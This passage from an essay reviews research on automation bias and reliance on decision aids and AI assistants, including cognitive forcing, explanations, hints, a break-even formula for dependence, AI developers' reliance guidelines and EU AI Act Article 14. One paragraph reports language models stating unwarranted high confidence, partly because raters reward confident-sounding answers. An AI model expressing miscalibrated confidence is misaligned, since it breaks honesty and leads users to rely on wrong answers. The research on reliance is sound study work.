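The results don't give *u* and *v* separately. But *u* can't be more than 1, so people followed at most 27% of the wrong signals overall and at most 42% for the longest tables. These people were much better at rejecting wrong advice than Skitka's students, probably because the light failed so often, they learned of each mistake immediately, and they had no joystick to attend to.

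These people scored 36.5 points higher by using their own judgement than the 50% they would have got by always obeying the aid. Yet they would have been right more often with no aid. A light that is wrong half the time gives no information about a yes-or-no question, so they should have ignored it. They were also slightly faster with the defective light than without one, which suggests that they still let it replace some of their own checking.

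The faulty aid did the most harm on long tables, which took the most work to check. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on short tables and 11 on long ones, so a firm that tested the aid only on short tables would have underestimated the harm. With only 20 people, these differences are imprecise, but they are consistent with the view that people rely on an aid more when checking is tedious.

In *How Correct and Defect Decision Support Systems Influence Trust, Compliance, and Performance*, Brauner, Calero Valdez and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people ran a simulated company in a supply chain for two rounds of 16 turns. Players ordered parts, invested in production quality and decided how thoroughly to inspect deliveries, while an aid recommended how much to order. The aid gave good recommendations throughout one round, but in the other it gave them for only the first five turns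 and then recommended about half as much as the company needed. Players got the two versions in random order, and 40 people finished both rounds.

| | Correct aid | Defective aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 4,479 | −17,275 |
| Trust in the aid | 70% | 53% |
| Reported compliance with the aid | 48% | 32% |

Players noticed that something was wrong. The recommended orders were clearly below customer demand, penalties for late delivery rose sharply, and trust and compliance both fell. But players changed the recommended order only slightly more often than with the correct aid (an average of 10.4 times compared with 9.0), and the difference could be due to chance.

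Nobody played without the aid, so the loss doesn't show that players would have done better without it. It also can't be used to calculate *u* and *v*, because players could raise an order by a little or a lot. Someone who doubled the recommendation and someone who added ten parts would both have changed the order once. As in other business games, one early mistake could also keep costing a player money.

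Players who reported following the defective aid more closely were less satisfied with how they had done. Ordering was only one of their three tasks, so some may have realised that the company was doing badly but kept following the aid because they had not yet worked out why.

### When a good aid goes out of date

*An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment*, a dissertation by John Whitfield Briggs, used an accounting task to test what people do when a decision aid goes out of date. Participants repeatedly predicted a factory's overhead costs with the aid's help. Partway through, conditions changed and the aid's recommendations became inaccurate.

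People relied on the aid before the change and kept relying on it afterwards, to their detriment. Earlier accounting studies examined only a single decision, so they could not show whether people adjust. Briggs found that feedback helped people rely on the aid when it was good and reduced over-reliance when it wasn't. The timing of the recommendation within the task also mattered.

He found no evidence that people who were more confident about the task relied less on the aid. But in Lee and Moray's milk plant experiments, self-confidence was half the explanation for who took over. The accountants' task may have been too unfamiliar for their confidence to mean much. Unlike with the traffic light, people with the aid also took longer to finish. They were therefore not using it simply to save time.

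When conditions change and a model becomes less accurate, the weight of advice determines how much of the model's error enters the user's forecast. Suppose that a manager's own estimates are accurate on average, and so are the model's until a large retailer closes half its shops. After that, the model's forecasts are 1,000 dryers too high. If she continues to give the model a weight of 0.8, her final forecasts will be 800 too high, and reducing the weight to 0.3 will still leave them 300 too high. To remove the whole error, she has to stop using the model or correct its forecasts for the closures.

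Suppose a user choosing between two options accepts 95% of a model's recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. While the model is right 90% of the time, her accuracy is 86%. If conditions change and the model's accuracy falls to 50%, the same behaviour will reduce hers to 50%, which is no better than chance, even if she could have done much better alone.

### Players who adjusted to the aid

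People can avoid relying too much on poor advice. In an online game with more than 400 people, players relied on a decision aid roughly in proportion to its accuracy (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022, *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*). They chose where to drill for oil on three maps of 1,024 squares each, with 25 attempts per map, and saw how much oil they had found after each attempt. Drilling in forest, but not in desert, carried an environmental cost.

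Some players had no aid. Others received a recommendation before each attempt, from an aid of high, medium or low accuracy. Some versions of the aid ignored the environmental cost, and the experimenters told players so.

People tended to score higher with the aid because they followed its recommendations. Solans and colleagues saw neither over-reliance on the advice nor a general aversion to it. They describe their aids as less accurate than people working alone, so the result is a practical example of the third case in Lehner and colleagues' table, in which users gain from an aid that is worse than they are.

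Several features of the game made the aid easier to judge than in the cockpit. Players had one task, made 75 decisions and saw a result after each. Neighbouring squares contained similar amounts of oil, so even an inaccurate recommendation could point to a promising area. But the people with the faulty traffic light also had one task and immediate feedback, and they still followed it too often. Solans and colleagues measured reliance by the distance between the recommended square and the one a player chose, which may partly explain the difference. A player who drilled nearby counted as partly relying on the aid, and this was often a good compromise that isn't available to someone who has to answer yes or no.

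After the game, Solans and colleagues asked players how much they trusted the aid and how reliable they found it. Their answers varied less with the aid's accuracy than their drilling choices did. Players had partly adjusted to a poor aid without fully recognising how poor it was.

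## What reduces over-reliance without losing the benefit?

Several designs make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they can also make people reject correct advice, so decisions often end up no better. How well people perform without the aid seems to depend on how much of the work it leaves to them, but few researchers have tested this by taking the aid away.

In the oil game, players saw the result of every attempt, which probably helped them adjust to a poor aid. Most users don't get this feedback, so designers have looked for other ways to make them careful.

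General scepticism can lower accuracy because it leads people to reject correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. The production manager who accepted 90% of her model's correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones was right 80% of the time. Her accuracy rose to 84% when she rejected more of the wrong ones but no more of the correct ones. If a remedy lowered both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, her accuracy would fall to 68%.

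### Showing how the system works

If a manager can see that her planning model assumes stable demand and treats overtime as expensive, she can reason the same way when the model is down. In *Marketing Decision Support System Openness*, Demoulin (2007) presents this kind of openness as a way to improve managers' understanding of marketing.

If users do learn in this way, an open system should have a smaller reliance effect, but the effect can also shrink because the aid has become less useful. In the invented production game, the aid added 15 points and users were 1 point behind after losing it, so the reliance effect was 16. Openness could reduce that to 10 by teaching users enough to stay 5 points ahead without the aid. The effect would also fall to 10 if users learned no more than before and the open aid added only 9 points, with users still 1 point behind after losing it.

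Understanding a system can also make people think they can outperform it. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had 609 people run a simulated bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order. For thirty rounds, everyone except a control group chose an order, saw a decision aid's recommendation, and then chose either their own order or the aid's.

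| What people saw | Rounds in which they took the aid's order |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 45% |
| Recommendation and why the aid makes it | 47% |
| Recommendation and how the aid calculates it | 40% |
| Recommendation and both explanations | 36% |
| Recommendation and the aid's running profit beside their own | 48% |

Only 52 of the 609 people earned more than the aid, and participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following it. The full explanation therefore made under-reliance worse. Altintas and colleagues attribute this to "computational overconfidence", in which people who understood the calculation believed they could improve on it. They also describe a retail company where managers followed an opaque neural network more than the simple moving average it replaced.

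People who saw the explanations may still have learned something about ordering bread. Everyone played the last ten rounds without the aid, which would have been a good test of this, but the paper doesn't report the results of those rounds.

An explanation is more likely to help people reject wrong advice if it makes the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, which fits the view that people try to save effort. A manager can reject a schedule at a glance if the model highlights two conflicting jobs on the same machine, but three paragraphs about the model's reasoning may take longer to check than making a new schedule. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

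In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation. Showing the complete solution reduced this reliance further. But reading a complete solution gives people little practice at finding one, so it may be a poor way to learn.

### Suggesting an answer or supplying information

*Decisional guidance* is help with the judgements that a system leaves to its user. *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance* (Montazemi, Wang and colleagues, 1996) compared two kinds in experiments with 282 people. Suggestive guidance proposes what to do, while informative guidance supplies relevant information and leaves the conclusion to the user.

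On the simpler task, people did better with suggestions. On the more complex one, they did better with information, and those who got suggestions did no better than people with pencil and paper. A firm might let its model suggest routine reorders but have it show sales history when a manager is planning a new product. The two tasks may have differed in more than complexity, though, and people were scored while they still had the guidance.

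### Making people think before they see the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they don't accept advice automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three designs, in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

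The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The results for that first step were:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

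Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that where it was right, people were correct on about 72% of meals when they saw the advice at once and about 67% with forcing. In every 100 meals, forcing gained nearly 5 correct answers where the AI was wrong and lost nearly 4 where it was right. These figures are rough, and the loss may be due to chance. But when right advice is three times as common as wrong advice, a remedy aimed at wrong advice can easily lose as many correct answers as it gains.

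Participants could have been right 75% of the time by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient. Even with forcing, for every 100 meals they made about 25 mistakes where the AI was right and about 18 where it was wrong. Under-reliance was therefore the bigger problem, and forcing did not reduce it.

Users also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a firm that let its staff choose might end up with the least protective design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests such designs in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

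On the whole task, including the substitute, forcing clearly helped only people with a high *need for cognition*, who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, their share of correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. *AI Watchdog* also reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was greatest among people with a low need for cognition.

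Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest interruptions for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A planning model could prompt the manager for their own figure only when a product is new or the forecast differs sharply from last year's sales. The study's results cover only the choices people made while the AI was available, so they don't show whether thinking first also helps people learn.

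### Teaching a procedure instead of giving an answer

An aid can also tell people how to decide. Becker and colleagues call this "boosting" in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*. Their software works out a good strategy for a type of decision and turns it into short instructions.

In one mortgage task, people chose among three plans, each with separate interest rates for the first year, the next five years and the following 25. They could uncover only three of the nine rates. As an aid, some people received instructions to start with the long-term rates, which matter most for the total cost. They chose the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for people without the instructions.

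The form of the instructions mattered too. In an earlier experiment with 42 people, those who had step-by-step instructions followed the strategy in 85% of their clicks and took 21 seconds per problem, compared with 69% and 32 seconds for those who had a flowchart of the same strategy.

The people with the aid kept a steady lead, but Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these people understood why the long-term rates mattered or simply did what they thought the experimenters wanted. The researchers did not take the aid away to find out.

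They also describe a tutor that Callaway and colleagues built to teach people a strategy they could then use alone. After each step, it praised people who had followed the best strategy and made the others wait. People who used the tutor later planned better in a different task. This is better evidence of lasting learning, although the tutor gave feedback on each step, which the mortgage instructions did not.

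A procedure suits only the decisions it was designed for. Someone who expects to sell her house and repay the loan after six years has little reason to consider later rates, so she would look at the wrong numbers if she followed the mortgage instructions. But she can read the instructions and see why they don't apply, which is harder with a bare recommendation for plan C.

### Warnings, feedback and stated confidence

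General warnings seem to offer little protection. Students in Skitka's cockpit study knew their aid could be wrong and still followed 65% of its wrong prompts. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little. But a general warning doesn't identify which advice is bad, so people who take it seriously may also reject good advice.

Feedback can affect reliance more selectively, as it did in Briggs's accounting experiment, because users learn when the system's performance changes. In the bread shop, adding the aid's running profit to its recommendation raised trust from 4.1 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, and people used the aid about as often. That was reasonable because the aid was good. But a running total changes slowly. If a model earns $1,000 a month for thirty months and then loses $1,000, its total is still $29,000. A manager would notice the loss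 sooner from last month's result.

*Beyond Accuracy* suggests that stating the AI's confidence could direct people to the doubtful cases. However, in a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who were told the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

Conversational assistants often express more confidence than they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which language models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Those models are old now, but one likely cause of overconfidence is how developers train assistants. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the people who rate answers often prefer the ones that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Readers also tend to take a plain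 statement as a confident one.

Adding phrases such as "I think" to a model's answers doesn't reliably reduce over-reliance. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese readers were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer. Overall, Japanese readers' risk of over-reliance was 1.5 times that of English readers. A designer who tested the wording only in English would have missed this difference.

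*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing how uncertain an assistant was. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relationships stated in an answer made people less likely to follow links or search the web, possibly because they took the marks as a sign that someone had already checked the rest. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Designers can't assume that any of these displays will make users check the right things.

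### Hints, friction and feedback on how people use AI

An assistant that is always right can't cause over-reliance, but it can still keep people from practising, so researchers have also tested remedies by measuring how people perform after the assistant is taken away. Bastani and colleagues did this with their two mathematics chatbots and found that the one that gave hints largely avoided the harm done by the one that gave answers.

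Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an assistant built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, while they practised fractions, then removed it without warning. In the second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had had the assistant solved 71% of the final problems alone, compared with 77% for those who had not. Results varied with how people said they had used it:

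| Main use of the assistant | People | Problems solved alone | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had the assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning. The groups had similar scores on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems. The 89% for those who ignored the assistant also suggests that the groups differed from the start, since an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fractions.

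*Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided, unrestricted and no AI help in an undergraduate statistics course. On the final exam, which students took without help, the guided group scored about 14 points higher than either other group, but both differences could be due to chance. On the quiz with the clearest results, the guided group scored 23 points higher than students with no AI (95% confidence interval 5 to 39). If larger studies confirm this, guided help would improve learning as well as prevent harm.

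ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have learning modes that ask guiding questions. Asking users to reason first can preserve their contribution, but it takes effort. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant asked questions to draw out people's own ideas. The quality of the ideas did not drop and people still felt the ideas were theirs, but they found the work harder. The paper also cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. Others may get the answer elsewhere.

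Maier and colleagues therefore tried to change how people used an assistant without restricting it. In their experiment, 704 people in Britain practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. After each problem, some people read a short message on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding. Others could earn 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no help or just guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer. The points were worth no money.

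| | Asked for complete answer | Correct in practice | Correct without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Across the two AI groups that received feedback, people got about 66% right without AI, compared with 60% across the two that did not. The feedback groups also kept the full benefit of AI during practice. The evidence is fairly weak, because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Maier and colleagues counted the result as significant because they had planned to test only for an improvement. Feedback also only brought people back to about the level of those who had never had AI.

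Feedback mainly made people less likely to request complete answers on consecutive problems. People who had requested a complete answer did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but did not clearly reduce requests for complete answers and did not improve test scores.

Friction may also explain the small gap between the "AI only" and "No AI" groups. People had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, and fewer than 40% of the "AI only" group ever did. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Having to ask interrupts people less than a 30-second wait does, and anyone who needs the answer can still get it. But Maier and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one that gave complete answers without being asked, so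 they can't show that the extra step kept the gap small.

People in these two experiments took the test within minutes of practising. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that earlier studies of unaided performance, including the one by Liu and colleagues, can't replace a delayed test of whether people can check a claim themselves. Maier and colleagues also set up their assistant to give correct answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether feedback helps people spot a wrong one.

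## When is it reasonable to depend on a system?

Depending on a system is usually reasonable when it is nearly always available and someone can catch its serious mistakes. Outages alone are rarely a good reason to give up a useful aid. Unnoticed mistakes are a better reason, but firms can't easily count them. AI developers and the European Union have written rules about reliance, but it is hard to check whether those rules protect anyone.

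### Why dependence is often harmless

Few people regret that they no longer do long division by hand. Most adults are probably worse at it than they were at school, but this does them almost no harm because a calculator is nearly always within reach and hardly ever gets a sum wrong. If someone types an extra zero, a rough estimate is often enough to show that the answer can't be right.

Keeping up a skill also has drawbacks. If a production manager plans by hand every fourth month to stay in practice, her schedules will probably be worse in those months and she will have less time to call customers. If she never needs to plan by hand, the firm benefits little from the practice. She also depends on an accountant and an electrician, and she isn't expected to learn their jobs in case they fall ill.

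A planning model is less dependable than a calculator. The rules of arithmetic stay the same, but the model's supplier may go bankrupt, or its forecasts may become useless because a large retailer closes half its shops. A manager who has not made a schedule for years may also no longer be able to make a rough estimate of her own to check the model's answer.

### How often can the aid be missing?

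The earlier calculation for the production game also gives a limit on how often an aid can be missing. Compared with people who never had it, its users gain *g* points per decision while it is available and lose *l* points when it is absent. If it is absent for a share *q* of decisions, dependence pays when:

*q* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

With the game's values of *g* = 15 and *l* = 1, the limit is about 94%. If *l* were 30, planners who lost the aid would score 85 while people who never had it scored 115, and the limit would fall to a third (15/45).

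| Loss without the aid (*l*) | Break-even absence | Average advantage, absent 1% of the time | Average advantage, absent 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 14.84 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 33% | 14.55 | −3.0 |

For software that is down three or four days a year, whether users' loss of ability is slight or severe makes a difference of only 0.29 points per decision. This is the best argument for accepting dependence.

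In the investment game that Bauer and colleagues ran, *g* was 11.5 percentage points and *l* was 3.2, so the limit was 11.5/14.7, or about 78%. The players had to make only half of their decisions alone, which is below that limit.

The same reasoning gives a worrying result for the Polish colonoscopy doctors. They found adenomas less often with the AI system on than they had before it arrived, so *g* was negative if the system caused the whole fall in their unaided detection rate. Depending on it would then not be worthwhile even if it never failed. However, other changes that winter may explain the figures.

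A firm can easily overestimate *g* by comparing its staff's results with the aid to the same people's results without it. When *g* is 15 and *l* is 30, switching the model off for a week lowers scores by 45 points. The firm might conclude that the model adds 45 points per decision, but 30 of those points reflect ability the planners would have had if they had never used it. This overestimate grows as the planners become more dependent on the model.

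### What the condition leaves out

If decisions made during an outage matter *k* times as much as others, the limit becomes *g* / (*g* + *kl*). With *l* = 30 and *k* = 10, the limit falls from 33% to about 5%. A large *k* is quite plausible, since a storm that cuts off the factory's computers may also delay its deliveries.

A firm might also do this calculation in the first year, when its planners are barely out of practice, but lose the model ten years later, after the last person who planned by hand has retired. If the loss is permanent, as it was when the accountants lost their software, the cost depends mostly on how long people take to relearn the work.

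An outdated model is still available, so its bad advice doesn't count towards *q*. The firm could switch it off and treat those months as an outage if someone noticed the problem in time. In Briggs's accounting experiment, people kept relying on the aid after it became inaccurate.

The most important omission is serious mistakes that nobody catches. Let *e* be the share of decisions in which this happens, and *h* the cost of each one. If the aid is never absent and adds *g* points in all other decisions, dependence pays only when:

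*e* < *g* / (*g* + *h*)

With *g* = 15 and *h* = 500, the limit is 2.9%, so an aid that never goes down would do more harm than good if three serious mistakes got through in every 100 decisions.

Dependence can raise *e* as well as *l*. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake in 4% of decisions. A planner who has stayed in practice catches half of these mistakes, so 2% of decisions still contain one and the model gives a net gain of 4.7 points per decision. A planner who has lost the skill catches only a tenth, which leaves mistakes in 3.6% of decisions and turns the gain into a net loss of 3.5 points. Skill is therefore useful even if the aid always starts, a benefit the original formula leaves out.

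The firm can read *q* from its logs, but it has no record of mistakes that nobody noticed. It could estimate *e* by having someone rework a random sample of decisions by hand, as long as it still employs someone who can.

Losses may also fall on other people. Suppose an outage costs the firm only 1 point per decision but costs its customers 29, because their orders arrive late. The firm will accept the model even if it is unavailable 90% of the time, while anyone who includes the customers' losses would reject it if it were unavailable more than a third of the time. In medicine, the hospital may gain from faster examinations, but the patient suffers if the doctor misses a growth.

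Finally, people may value a skill for itself. Scott Morton's chess player might win more games by letting the computer play every endgame and still wish he could play them himself. It is easy to add points for this to the formula, but only the player can decide how many.

### What AI developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, treats a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would "endorse on reflection" relying on it in this way. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest. When people come to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares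 about their having other sources of support.

This standard suits skills that people value for their own sake. Two people can ask for the same program, and one may want only the program while the other wants to understand it. The standard also guards against an assistant that insists on teaching people who are in a hurry. That would be paternalistic, and Anthropic calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

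People's endorsement of their own reliance is a weaker guide when they don't know what they are losing. The production manager can't sensibly endorse a fall in her planning ability that she has never noticed. The programmers in METR's experiment didn't notice that AI was slowing them down. It may also be hard to tell from a request what someone wants, since a request for code looks much the same whether they want to finish a job or learn a new library.

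The passage on reliance in Anthropic's constitution concerns the user's own interest, so it doesn't settle what Claude should do when a doctor is happy to rely on it but a patient would be harmed as a result. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic asks Claude to consider the interests of people other than the user.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its corresponding document, the Model Spec, around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Taken literally, this is more demanding than Anthropic's standard, because a person can endorse reliance that doesn't strengthen any ability.

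Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new Spec in which someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may consider that the person once said they wanted predictable hours, but it must make that assumption visible and let them correct it. This could help with a problem Herdagdelen and colleagues found, where analysts adopted an agent's choice of method, seemingly without noticing that there was a choice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company had also added a section in August on being clear about capabilities and limits. Users need that information to judge when to rely on a model.

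OpenAI wants its models to help people reflect without deciding for them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants would undermine human agency. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but should not act as if the user had decided not to send it. By the same reasoning, a model could tell the production manager that she is getting no practice at planning, then give her the figure she asked for.

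The question is harder when people ask in advance for protection from their own later requests. thezvi discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first, but it should order the cake if the user explicitly cancels the earlier instruction. thezvi thinks people should be able to make such instructions harder to cancel. Under the same rule, a student who asked for only hints could still get the complete answer by insisting on it, much as people could with Maier and colleagues' assistant.

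OpenAI deals with emotional reliance separately and has added it to the standard safety tests for new models. Search Engine Journal reports that the company uses the term for signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. But a test for attachment would not detect a manager who depends on ChatGPT for every schedule without feeling attached to it.

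Both companies also have a commercial reason to welcome dependence, since people who can't work without a product are likely to keep paying for it. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Anthropic says it wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it improves their lives. These stated intentions don't remove the commercial incentive.

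### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a rule on automation bias. It applies to high-risk systems, which the law treats as a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A planning model for dryers would probably not be one. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to:

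- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The rule on awareness is meant especially for decision support systems, which give information or recommendations for a person's decision. It does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the 2026 amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

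Results from the warned students in Skitka's cockpit experiment suggest that awareness alone is weak protection. The right to override a system is of little use to an overseer who can no longer tell when it is wrong, and Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether overseers can still do the task without the system. Johannes Walter, a researcher at Germany's ZEW economic research institute, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

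Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. In Skitka's second experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors, but the two people watched the screen together. Separate checks might work better, because neither person can assume that the other has already looked.

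Responsibility is also divided between the provider, which designs the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it and decides how many cases each person must review in an hour. Both can contribute to automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming the bias in the law. If a tired official approves a wrong recommendation on a badly designed screen, it may be hard to establish whether the provider or the deployer failed to protect her from automation bias.

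### Could anyone check?

Outsiders can check some of the developers' promises by looking at conversations. For example, testers could tell Claude they want to learn to program, then count how often it explains its code and how often it just supplies it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe similar tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic says Claude's answers might not always match its constitution.

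A conversation can't show whether someone would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on an assistant, or whether they have become more able to act for themselves. Researchers could find out more by testing people without the assistant, showing them how much they had learned or lost compared with a control group, and asking whether they wanted to keep using it in the same way. Some would probably be happy to, but others might switch to hints, which would suggest that they had not endorsed how they were relying on it.

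Parts of Article 14 are much easier to inspect. An official can press the stop button, read the instructions and ask to see how the provider warns overseers about automation bias. But an overseer who explains automation bias correctly in an interview can still follow a wrong recommendation. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on applying the article.

A hospital could test this directly by planting errors in a copy of its diagnostic system and recording how often its doctors rejected the wrong recommendations and accepted the correct ones. It would also need to test the same doctors without the system, to find out whether those who missed an error had trusted the system too much or could no longer read the scan. Article 14 does not require either test or set a passing score.
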